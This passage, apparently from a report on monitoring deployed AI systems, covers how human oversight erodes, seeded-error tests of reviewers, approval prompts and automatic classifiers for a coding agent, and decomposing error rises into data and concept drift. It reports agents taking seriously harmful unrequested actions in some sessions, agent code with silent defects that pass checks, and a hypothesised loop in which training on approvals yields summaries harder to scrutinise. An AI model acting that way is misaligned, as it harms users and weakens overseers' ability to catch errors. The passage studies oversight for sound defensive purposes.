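The catch rate can be no higher than the intervention rate divided by the model's error rate, because the false-override rate can't be negative. If an audit finds that the model still errs on 10% of claims, an intervention rate of 5.12% means that reviewers catch at most about 51% of the errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, recommends comparing the intervention rate with the error rate. According to the paper, someone who never overrides a system with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing it, even if the process document requires review.

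### Self-driving cars and disengagement reports

California's reports on self-driving car tests are an older example of the same ambiguity. For years, the state required companies testing these cars to report "disengagements", in which a human safety driver takes control because the technology has failed or the driver suspects a problem. Nine companies reported 2,578 disengagements for 2016, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*.

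Companies and reporters treated the figures as a measure of progress. Waymo (2019) announced that its disengagement rate had halved to 0.09 per 1,000 miles in 2018, or one every 11,017 miles. For 2019, Claims Journal (2020) reported 13,219 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 12,221 for Cruise.

Like the insurer's intervention rate, a disengagement rate depends on how often the car goes wrong, how often the driver notices and how often the driver takes over needlessly. A lower rate could mean a better car, easier roads or a less attentive driver. The companies also counted different events. Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country* notes that Cruise listed only disengagements from "planned tests", and that Nissan left out disengagements at the start or finish of a drive while Nvidia included them.

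Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* argues that the measure also encouraged companies to test in less difficult conditions. It quotes a tweet in which Waymo, despite its earlier announcement, denied that the measure gave relevant insights into its technology. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) proposed replacing disengagement reports with data on safety-relevant events, such as police notices of traffic violations, and adopted new regulations in April 2026. These events are closer to the harm that regulators care about, but they are rarer than disengagements, so a change in their rate takes longer to detect.

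### Seeded-error tests

A seeded-error test, which hides known mistakes in the ordinary queue, can distinguish between the insurer's two histories. Pistillo and colleagues cite two established uses in the United States. Airport security staff see images of fictitious weapons in their live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must test samples whose results the regulator knows but has not disclosed.

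Suppose that the insurer seeds 60 wrong recommendations in a month. Reviewers who still catch 80% of errors will find about 48, and reviewers who catch 35% will find about 21. For such counts Srivastava uses exact 95% confidence intervals, which come to:

| Seeds caught | Estimated catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 48 of 60 | 80% | 68% to 89% |
| 21 of 60 | 35% | 23% to 48% |
| 60 of 60 | 100% | 94% to 100% |

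The first two intervals don't overlap, so 60 seeds are enough to tell these histories apart, but too few for finer distinctions. Srivastava proposes that the insurer set a minimum catch rate before the test and accept the result only if the lower end of the interval reaches it. If the minimum is 70%, catching 48 of 60 seeds (80%) would fall short. Catching 160 of 200, also 80%, would pass because the lower end would be about 74%.

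Once the insurer knows the catch rate and the false-override rate, it can rearrange the identity to find the model's error rate:

e = (intervention rate − f) / (c − f).

With c at 35% and f at 1.8%, this gives an error rate of 0.0332 / 0.332, or 10%, so the insurer learns, without waiting for labels on live claims, that the model has not improved. The interval for the catch rate gives an error rate between 7% and 16%. The calculation also needs a good estimate of f, which the insurer can get by including claims with recommendations it knows to be correct. It would need several hundred, because reviewers would wrongly override only 1.8% of them.

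Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest published test of this kind on people supervising an AI agent. The company had 1,053 paid professional testers work with its coding agent, Claude Code, which asked for permission before each action. During each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it, and the share was lower late in long sessions. The sample size puts the true figure for such testers between about 12% and 16%. But the testers worked in a test environment, with less to lose than people protecting their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for an automated alternative. The result is strong evidence that approval prompts can fail badly, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often an insurer's adjusters would catch errors.

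When an automatic monitor chooses which cases reviewers see, seeded errors should go through the monitor first, so that the test covers both the monitor and the reviewers. If the monitor flags 90% of the errors and reviewers recognise 80% of those, together they catch 72%. Pistillo and colleagues want frontier AI companies to report the share of seeded errors that the monitor and reviewers together miss. They found no published test of the people who review what these companies' monitors flag.

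### The costs of seeding

Reviewing 60 extra claims takes about 6 of the team's 1,000 hours, but someone also has to write realistic claims and keep them secret. Reviewers may learn to recognise them, for instance from a repeated policy number or an implausible name. Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded tests probably overstate detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends treating test cases as sensitive and rotating them. Srivastava warns that seeding can be gamed and, for high-consequence risks, would not credit self-measured results from the team running the system.

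Seeded errors can also differ from real ones. Suppose that reviewers catch 95% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones, and that the model makes equal numbers of each. The true catch rate is 62.5%, but a set of seeds in which 90% are obvious would give an estimate of 88.5%. Past errors make realistic seeds, but they include only errors that somebody found, so the kinds that are hardest to detect may be missing.

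Seeding makes errors more common, which may affect how carefully people look. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model reviewing financial drafts with planted mistakes checked more when the experimenters told it that errors were more frequent. Human reviewers might also check more if they notice more errors. Adding 60 errors to the insurer's 1,000 makes little difference, but if a model makes only 10 errors in 10,000 cases, adding 60 makes errors seven times as common.

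The most serious risk is that a seeded claim reaches a customer. If reviewers catch 80% of the 60 wrong recommendations, they will approve 12, and if they catch 35%, they will approve 39. The insurer needs a block after the review step that stops every seeded claim before any money or letter goes out, and it should test the block before seeding any claims. Anthropic avoided the problem by changing only the text that testers saw, so approving the dangerous command ran nothing dangerous.

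### The box-ticking objection

A fair criticism of oversight metrics is that they encourage reviewers to meet the targets rather than review carefully. If the insurer demands 100% coverage and at least 6 minutes per claim, a reviewer can open a claim, answer emails for 6 minutes and approve it. Coverage, review time and backlog will all look perfect. A minimum time also penalises an experienced adjuster who sees the problem in 2 minutes.

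People who make a real effort to oversee a system can still miss defects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in their work but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

It is best to judge reviewers by the errors they detect, because they can leave a case open on screen or complete a long checklist without checking the recommendation. A seeded-error test measures detection by inserting known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. Reviewers can game this catch rate too, since overriding every recommendation catches 100% of the errors, so the insurer also has to track overrides of correct recommendations.

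Counts still have a narrower use as an early warning. Reviewers cannot catch errors in claims they never open, so a drop in coverage is a problem regardless of last month's test result, and the records show it the same day. The insurer could check the counts daily and use the seeded test to decide whether oversight still works. Keeping individual reviewers' times out of their performance targets would give them less reason to artificially improve their figures.

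### Agents: prompts, automatic approval and interruptions

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, so the owner must decide whether a case is a single action, a turn (the work between two user messages) or a whole session. The intervention rate for the same behaviour depends on that choice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that the person approving an agent's actions is often also the user who wants the task finished. This differs from the insurer's case, where reviewing is the reviewers' job.

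Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before running commands or modifying files. Users approved 97% of these prompts. That figure alone can't show whether they were careless, because most commands are safe and a careful user would approve most of them too. The 13.6% from the seeded test is far more informative. Users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. This suggests that they engage more with a few substantial decisions than with many small ones, although a plan may also give them more to disagree with.

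Approval rates also leave out every action that never produced a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, rules allow 80 of them, and the user reads and approves the other 20. The user has reviewed every prompt but only 20% of the actions. An owner should therefore log whether a person, a standing rule or an automatic check allowed each action.

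Users can also intervene by interrupting an agent while it is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns. Measuring only one of these would be misleading, because more automatic approval suggests weaker oversight and more interruption suggests stronger oversight. Anthropic attributes both changes to experienced users intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each step.

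The explanation is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many errors users caught. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An improved model is therefore a likely cause of the fall, but without a seeded test nobody can tell whether the staff's catch rate also changed.

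In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic approval the default for most individual and team subscribers. A classifier now checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, and the agent goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands used in the seeded test. Human approvals fall sharply after such a switch, but this is by design and so is not control drift. The change to the approved arrangement does need its own evidence. Control drift occurs if the new design relies on people to watch the agent and interrupt it, and they gradually stop doing so.

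*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues against requiring people to approve every action when volumes are high. It proposes that an accountable person define in advance which reversible actions an agent may take alone. People would be able to halt the agent and would check a sample of its actions afterwards. The paper predicts that this catches more errors than approving each action, but presents this as an untested hypothesis. A system's owner could test it by seeding the same errors under both arrangements and comparing how many of the errors people catch and how quickly. Speed matters because an error found in a later sample may already have caused damage.

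## Evidence that human oversight erodes

If a test shows that the insurer's reviewers catch fewer errors than the approved design assumed, they may have got worse since approval, or they may never have been as good as the insurer believed. Only a decline since approval is control drift. Researchers have to measure oversight at least twice, early and late, to demonstrate that decline, but many studies of people supervising AI measure oversight in a single session. Those studies still suggest that the 80% catch rate in the insurer's approved design could have been wrong from the start.

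### Why reviewers may catch less over time

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument in "Ironies of automation" (1983), which discusses the operators of industrial plants. Designers automate the routine work and leave a person to watch for trouble and take over when the automation fails. But the more the automation does, the less prepared the operator is to take over, because people lose skills they don't practise and find it hard to keep watching something that rarely goes wrong. Failures also tend to come in unusual conditions, which demand more skill than routine operation.

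Complacency means checking less because the system is usually right. Each of the insurer's eight adjusters reviews 1,250 claims a month, and when the model was approved, its recommendations were wrong on 125 of them. If its error rate fell to 1%, an adjuster would get 12 or 13 wrong recommendations a month and could easily stop expecting them. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described checking a system's work at first and becoming "mindless" once it seemed to be doing a good job.

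Fatigue comes from making many decisions, regardless of how reliable the system has been. Someone who has approved 60 prompts in an afternoon may not read the next one, even if the agent has already made mistakes. A break should reduce fatigue but not complacency.

Oversight can fail because there is too much to review, even when reviewers are neither complacent nor tired. In the wet winter, the insurer's team had 167 fewer hours than the claims required. The gap can be much larger with agents, a problem that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls "oversight saturation". Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent's reasoning, plans and tool calls are also hard to follow, because they are long, arrive quickly and are spread across several components.

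Loss of skill takes longer to develop and to reverse. Another of the 12 interviewees said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI.

The last cause is organisational pressure. Managers may set output targets, cut the time for each case or assign approval to someone who benefits from it. The patent examiners who searched less after a promotion reduced their hours were no less able than before. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want organisations to drop targets that discourage scrutiny and to have each output approved by someone who does not gain from it.

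These causes need different remedies. Hiring two more adjusters would reduce each adjuster's workload and probably some of the fatigue, but the new adjusters could become as complacent as the old ones.

### Weak oversight in a single session

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which researchers made an AI system fail while people were using it. The paper describes the 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from a classifier. The researchers told participants that the classifier had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its advice so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, then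 50%, and finally none. Half of the participants saw the advice before judging, while the other half judged first and could then revise their answer.

Accuracy with the classifier's advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The second group, who worked without advice, did not get significantly worse, so harder recordings or tiredness are unlikely to explain the drop. From the second block onwards, people with the advice did worse than the second group. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

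Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so each correct answer was a caught error. The catch rate was therefore 58%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In the first block, following every recommendation would have given 90% accuracy. Participants reached 81%, so they overrode between 10% and 21% of the correct recommendations, depending on how many of them caught the one wrong recommendation.

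Judging first did not help. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, and the others 65%. With 24 people in each group, chance could produce such a gap in a single block, so this is poor evidence that judging first does harm. Participants' confidence in their own diagnoses fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to question themselves instead of the classifier.

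This experiment shows weak oversight at one moment, not erosion, because the classifier got worse while the participants' own ability stayed about the same. The classifier's performance also collapsed far more quickly than in most real failures. In the last block, each sound was also mismatched with its picture, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The result should still worry an insurer that expects its reviewers to notice performance drift without being told of it.

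An earlier experiment on mammograms found the same deference among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Because all the readers saw the same ten correct suggestions first, the experiment shows that people defer to a system they have just learned to trust, but it cannot show whether their checking declined over time.

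AI agents are harder to supervise because their work can pass the available tests and still be wrong. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people each worked with a coding agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a silent defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants beforehand that the check covered only basic functions. In one task with a silent defect, the code ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

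Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows the silent-defect tasks across the two rounds of the experiment.

| What participants did | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 92% | 91% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
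| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect | 28% | 51% |

An owner who measured only whether people checked would have scored them above 90% in both rounds. Keyboard activity would also have been a misleading measure, because participants spent 62% of the time not typing in tasks where they fixed the defect, against about 43% in tasks where they missed it, perhaps because they were reading. Total time was more informative. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the difference must have been time spent on the repair itself.

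Oversight improved rather than eroded over the session. Participants saw their results between rounds, and one said this made them suspect a trap. Reviewers who learn which seeded errors they missed might improve in the same way, in which case the test would train them as well as measure them.

One smaller result does point towards complacency. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11. If the effect is real, a single success was enough to make people careless again. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. The study was also limited by uneven task difficulty, with participants fixing 8% of defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest, and by some participants putting in less effort because nothing was at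 stake.

### Decline within a session and with experience

Anthropic's seeded test of people supervising Claude Code comes closest to measuring erosion directly. Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, blocking about 17% of those that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier judging the same commands did equally well throughout the session.

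Each tester saw only one dangerous command, however, so the comparison is between different people, and those who approved everything quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. A decline within one session is also not control drift in itself. If the insurer's reviewers catch fewer errors every afternoon, and already did when the system was approved, the reference period includes that decline. It becomes control drift if the afternoon catch rate falls from month to month, or if longer shifts add more hours of tired reviewing. The insurer could check for this by recording the time of day at which reviewers see each seeded claim.

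Permission settings provide evidence over a longer period. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code users had rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. If an organisation had approved the agent on the assumption that a person would read every prompt, this fall in the share of actions that anyone reviews would be the simplest form of control drift. This fall is not enough to estimate how many more errors got through, because people who read the prompts were catching few of them anyway.

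In Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy, more experienced users approved actions automatically more often and also interrupted the agent more often. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust contributed, along with more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product.

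These data show that people change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience, but Anthropic had no catch rate to establish whether oversight eroded. The most experienced users are also a selected group, since people who dislike or distrust the agent presumably leave earlier. Every user started with manual approval by default, so some of the increase may come from people switching to settings they had wanted all along.

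The rise in interruptions doesn't rule out erosion either. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 10% of a new user's turns and the user interrupts half of those, or 5% of all turns. An experienced user sets harder tasks, so the agent makes a mistake in 20% of turns, and the user interrupts 45% of those, or 9% of all turns. Interruptions have nearly doubled, as they did in Anthropic's data, but the experienced user catches a smaller share of the mistakes, and uncaught mistakes have risen from 5% to 11% of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks could explain part of the rise.

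### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill is a colonoscopy study that Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. It compared colonoscopies that doctors at Polish centres performed without AI before and after the centres introduced an AI system for spotting polyps, which are growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A before-and-after comparison cannot exclude other causes, such as a change in patients or workload. Yuichi Mori, a co-author, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

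Mori also co-wrote a study that did not find this effect, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

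| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group had changed significantly from the first phase to the third. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp in the third phase were 0.93 times those in the first (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish fall from 28.4% to 22.4% corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.73, just outside that interval. The Norwegian data are therefore evidence against a loss as large as the Polish estimate, at least among experienced doctors, but they are compatible with a fall of up to about 5 percentage points. The Polish estimate is also uncertain (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5 points), so a loss of a few points would be compatible with both studies. However, the studies counted different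 kinds of polyp, and three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Both studies can detect erosion because they measure performance before and after a period of AI use, but they measure how well doctors work alone, not how well they supervise the AI. The two skills are most closely connected when the AI misses something. If the system fails to mark a polyp, the screen shows no recommendation to reject, and only a doctor who can find the polyp unaided will correct the mistake. An adjuster is in the same position when a claims model misses a sign of fraud. The insurer could check for this loss of skill by having adjusters decide some claims each month without seeing the recommendation, then comparing their accuracy with the same adjusters' accuracy at approval. This might also slow the loss, since Mitchell and colleagues propose regular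 work without AI to preserve skill.

### The argument that agents degrade their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues make the strongest claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent takes sustained attention, knowledge of the task and an understanding of what the agent is doing. People who delegate the task get less practice at all three. They fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code which passes its tests is correct or that an agent will do what its plan describes. Both examples come from research on experienced developers that Mitchell and colleagues cite. Because the shortcuts usually work, approval becomes routine, and the person is least able to step in when the agent does something rare and serious.

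Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop, which they have not observed, that was absent from the plants Bainbridge described. Developers often train models on people's reactions. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, and developers treat each approval as a sign of success, training can produce more such summaries, which are harder to scrutinise. Poor oversight would then make later oversight worse.

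Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adjust. Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but argue that explanations rely on the same attention and judgment that heavy use wears down, and can persuade people to accept a wrong answer.

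The argument is plausible at each step, but its support comes from separate studies of different people. Some of these studies looked at people using AI to write essays, which is different from supervising it. Mitchell and colleagues don't cite a study that follows the same overseers of an agent for months and measures what share of its errors they catch at the start and at the end. Without such a study, the claim that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them remains a well-motivated hypothesis.

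### Whether fewer approvals mean worse oversight

Anthropic interprets the same trend much more favourably. It argues that experienced users are still watching the agent and that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, so it opposes rules requiring a person to approve every action. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the agent, but the argument can still be judged on its merits.

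Research on developers partly supports Anthropic's interpretation. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that developers also exercise control before an agent starts work, by configuring it and planning the task with it, which an approval rate would not measure. However, the participants did little monitoring while the agent was running, and Anthropic's interpretation depends on that monitoring. Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell, and the two positions are compatible, since oversight may move to an earlier stage for some tasks and decay for others.

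Fewer human approvals can also coincide with less harm if something else checks the actions. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in which a classifier approved actions automatically. Users chose the approval mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

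Reviewers can be justified in trusting a system more after it improves, and the insurer can calculate how much more. At approval, the model made errors on 10% of claims and reviewers caught 80% of them, which left 2% of all claims with an uncorrected error. If the model's error rate falls to 4%, the catch rate can drop to 50% without raising that share above 2%. But if the error rate then returns to 10% and reviewers still catch only 50% of errors, 5% of claims will have an uncorrected error. Reviewers may not notice the deterioration, since most participants in the heart-sound experiment did not notice even a total failure.

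Much of the disagreement is therefore about the purpose of review. Reviewers can reasonably check a better model less if their job is to keep the current error rate acceptable, but if they are there to protect customers when the model fails, a long run of good results does not justify a lower catch rate. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it and see whether it works. The insurer's adjusters cannot test a payment decision that way, so the habits of experienced programmers may be a poor guide for them.

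If reviewers are directing their attention to the cases that matter, they should keep catching expensive errors even as they miss more trivial ones. If they have simply stopped looking, they should catch fewer of both. The insurer could test which is happening by planting errors in large and small claims and comparing how often reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a related measure, whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise. Anthropic's data on business customers are not encouraging. People were involved in 87% of the actions that agents took on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Complex tasks are not always risky, though, and checking each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

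## Telling the four kinds of drift apart

Each kind of drift needs a different repair. If fraudsters have found a new scheme, the insurer needs to retrain its model on recent claims, but retraining won't help if reviewers have stopped reading the files. To find out which has happened, the insurer has to compare all four indicators, because any one of them can change while the others stay the same.

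Suppose the insurer launches a phone app, and the share of claims arriving through it rises from 10% to 50%. The population stability index for the channel will be far above the alarm level. If app claims are no more likely to be fraudulent than other claims, and the model is wrong about them equally often, only data drift has occurred.

Concept drift can occur without the other kinds of drift if its effects cancel out. Suppose the model sends every claim without a receipt to investigation. Half of these claims are for theft and half are for storm damage, and when the model was approved, 60% of each type deserved investigation. A year later, 70% of the theft claims and 50% of the storm damage claims deserve it. The relationship between inputs and correct outputs has changed for both types, but the model is still wrong on 40% of these claims overall.

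Performance drift can occur without the other three kinds when the system itself changes. For example, an engineer might install an update that loads an outdated copy of the model, which misroutes 13% of claims instead of 10%. The claims, the correct routes and the reviewers' catch rate stay the same.

Control drift can occur alone, for example when an insurer's reviewers start approving claims after a few seconds and catch only 35% of the model's errors, down from 80%. The model still errs on 10% of claims, so its measured performance is stable, provided that the insurer scores the model's own recommendations against independent labels.

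### Common combinations

Several indicators often change together. In the table, the second column refers to what an audit would find for otherwise similar claims, and the catch rate comes from a seeded-error test.

| Inputs | Correct outputs for similar claims | Model's error rate | Catch rate | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same | Same | Same | A change that doesn't affect accuracy, such as the new app | Label a sample of the new claims to confirm |
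| Changed | Same | Higher | Same | More claims of a type on which the model often errs | Compare the error rate for each type of claim with the rate at approval |
| Same | Changed | Higher | Same | A new fraud scheme, a new rule or a missing variable | Ask investigators what the misjudged claims have in common |
| Changed | Changed | Higher | Same | A column that now means something different, or two separate changes | Check how the insurer records each input |
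| Same | Same | Higher | Same | A fault or an update in the system | Rerun old claims and compare the outputs with the stored ones |
| Changed | Same | Same | Lower | Claims that take longer to review, with no extra staff | Compare the review hours needed with the hours available |
| Same | Same | Same | Lower | Complacency, fatigue or pressure to work faster | Compare catch rates by reviewer, time of day and workload |
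| Same | Unknown | Apparently lower | Lower | Labels that come from the reviewers' own approvals | Have other people label a random sample |

The insurer can rarely fill in a complete row right away. In the first month it may know only that the inputs have changed and the catch rate hasn't, which fits three of the rows, and the labels that would distinguish them may take months to arrive. It therefore makes sense to start with quick checks, such as rerunning old claims. Naveed and colleagues point out that a visible decline can begin in data preparation, the model, the servers or the application that uses the outputs, so the insurer shouldn't look only at the model.

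Another check that needs no labels compares how much each input contributes to the model's outputs in the two periods. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) calls a difference in these contributions "explanation shift". In its experiments, the check detected changes in the inputs better than the best alternative. Like other checks without labels, it can't detect pure concept drift.

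Software might eventually do some of this sorting. *TRACE* is a benchmark of 1,918 simulated recordings of household tasks, each with one fault in the environment, the agent's perception, its decisions, the rules or who is in control. Models trained on these recordings identified which of these five layers had the fault with a macro-F1 score of about 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and which of ten mechanisms caused it with a score of about 0.49. But real systems can have several faults at once. The benchmark's human fault also involves a person taking over and acting unexpectedly, which is nearly the opposite of a reviewer who has stopped looking.

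### Splitting a rise in error

When the inputs and the error rates have both changed, the insurer will want to know how much each contributed. Suppose that at approval 80% of claims were simple, with an error rate of 7.5%, and 20% were complex, with an error rate of 20%. The overall error rate was 6% + 4% = 10%. Later, 60% of claims are simple, with the same error rate, and 40% are complex, with an error rate of 25%. The overall error rate is now 4.5% + 10% = 14.5%, a rise of 4.5 points.

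The insurer can divide the rise by changing the mix first and keeping the old error rates. The total goes from 10% to 12.5%, so data drift accounts for 2.5 points, and concept drift, the higher error rate on complex claims, accounts for the remaining 2. If the insurer changes the error rate first and keeps the old mix, the total goes from 10% to 11%, so concept drift accounts for 1 point and data drift for 3.5.

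The order matters because the two changes multiply. If w₁ and w₂ are the old and new shares of a type of claim, and e₁ and e₂ its old and new error rates, then

change in total error = Σ (w₂ − w₁)e₁ + Σ w₁(e₂ − e₁) + Σ (w₂ − w₁)(e₂ − e₁).

Here the three sums are 2.5, 1 and 1 percentage points. The third comes from the extra complex claims, which make up 20% of all claims and on which the model's error rate is now 5 points higher than it would have been at approval. This third sum would be zero if either change had not happened, and each calculation assigns it to whichever change comes second in that calculation.

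Economists know this as the index number problem. Since 1973 they have used the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition to divide, for example, a wage gap between men and women into a part due to different characteristics and a part due to different pay for the same characteristics. The answer depends on which group they take as the reference. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that this choice can reverse the conclusion. It compares hospital deaths among men and women in 139 subsets of intensive care data. Switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one component in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with a more complex pretrained model. Of those 76 reversals, 19 were statistically significant at the 5% level.

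The insurer could get such a reversal too. Suppose the mix changes as before, but the error rate on simple claims rises from 7.5% to 25% while the rate on complex claims stays at 20%. The larger share of complex claims adds 2.5 points to the overall error rate when calculated with the old rates, but subtracts 1 point with the new ones, because complex claims now have the lower error rate.

### What published methods do about the order

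Two groups of researchers began applying such decompositions to model performance at about the same time. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare error rates on a shared mix, which gives most weight to cases that are common in both periods. If p and q are a claim type's shares in the two periods, its weight is proportional to pq/(p + q). For the insurer this gives a mix of 72% simple and 28% complex claims. The calculation then has three steps:

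1. Moving from the approval mix to the shared mix at the old error rates adds 1 point.
2. Switching to the new error rates on the shared mix adds 1.4 points.
3. Moving from the shared mix to the current mix at the new error rates adds 2.1 points.

The first and third steps measure data drift, and the second measures concept drift.

| Method | Data drift | Concept drift |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 2.5 points | 2 points |
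| Change the error rates first | 3.5 points | 1 point |
| Average of both orders (Shapley values) | 3 points | 1.5 points |
| Shared mix | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |

The shared mix also leaves out any kind of claim that appears in only one period, because nobody can compare its error rates across periods. When there are many features, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell the periods apart and give more weight to the cases it can't place confidently. They tested the method on shifts they had built themselves. A model that predicted employment from census data was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes and about 2 points to a different population. The researchers had left education, which differs between the states, out of the model. When they added it and retrained the model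 on West Virginia, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

In another test, a model trained only on people aged 25 or under was applied to people of all ages. The method attributed a 17.4-point drop in accuracy to the different population and almost nothing to a changed relationship. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%, so the method had identified the right kind of repair in a case where the cause was known. It needs labelled cases from both periods and only works for measures that are averages over individual cases, which excludes the F1 score.

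Quintero and colleagues criticise averaging because it can combine two figures of opposite sign. In the reversal above, 2.5 and −1 average to 0.75, which hides the disagreement. They recommend reporting both orders. This seems the best default for the insurer because it takes one extra line and shows how much of the answer depends on the method.

Averaging also doesn't identify causes. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which two different causes raise a model's error by the same amount, so their method requires the user to specify which variables influence which. The earlier rise in doubtful claims had a single cause but showed up as both data drift and concept drift.

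An owner choosing a repair can avoid the problem of order by asking how much each repair would help. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a way to estimate this for individual production problems without current labels. In the insurer's case, bringing the error rate on complex claims back to 20% would lower the total by 2 points, from 14.5% to 12.5%. Sending the extra complex claims to a specialist team, which would restore the model's old mix, would lower the model's error rate by 3.5 points, to 11%. Together the gains come to 5.5 points, more than the original rise, because either repair removes the shared point. That doesn't matter if the insurer only wants to know which repair to make first.

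### When error within a group misleads

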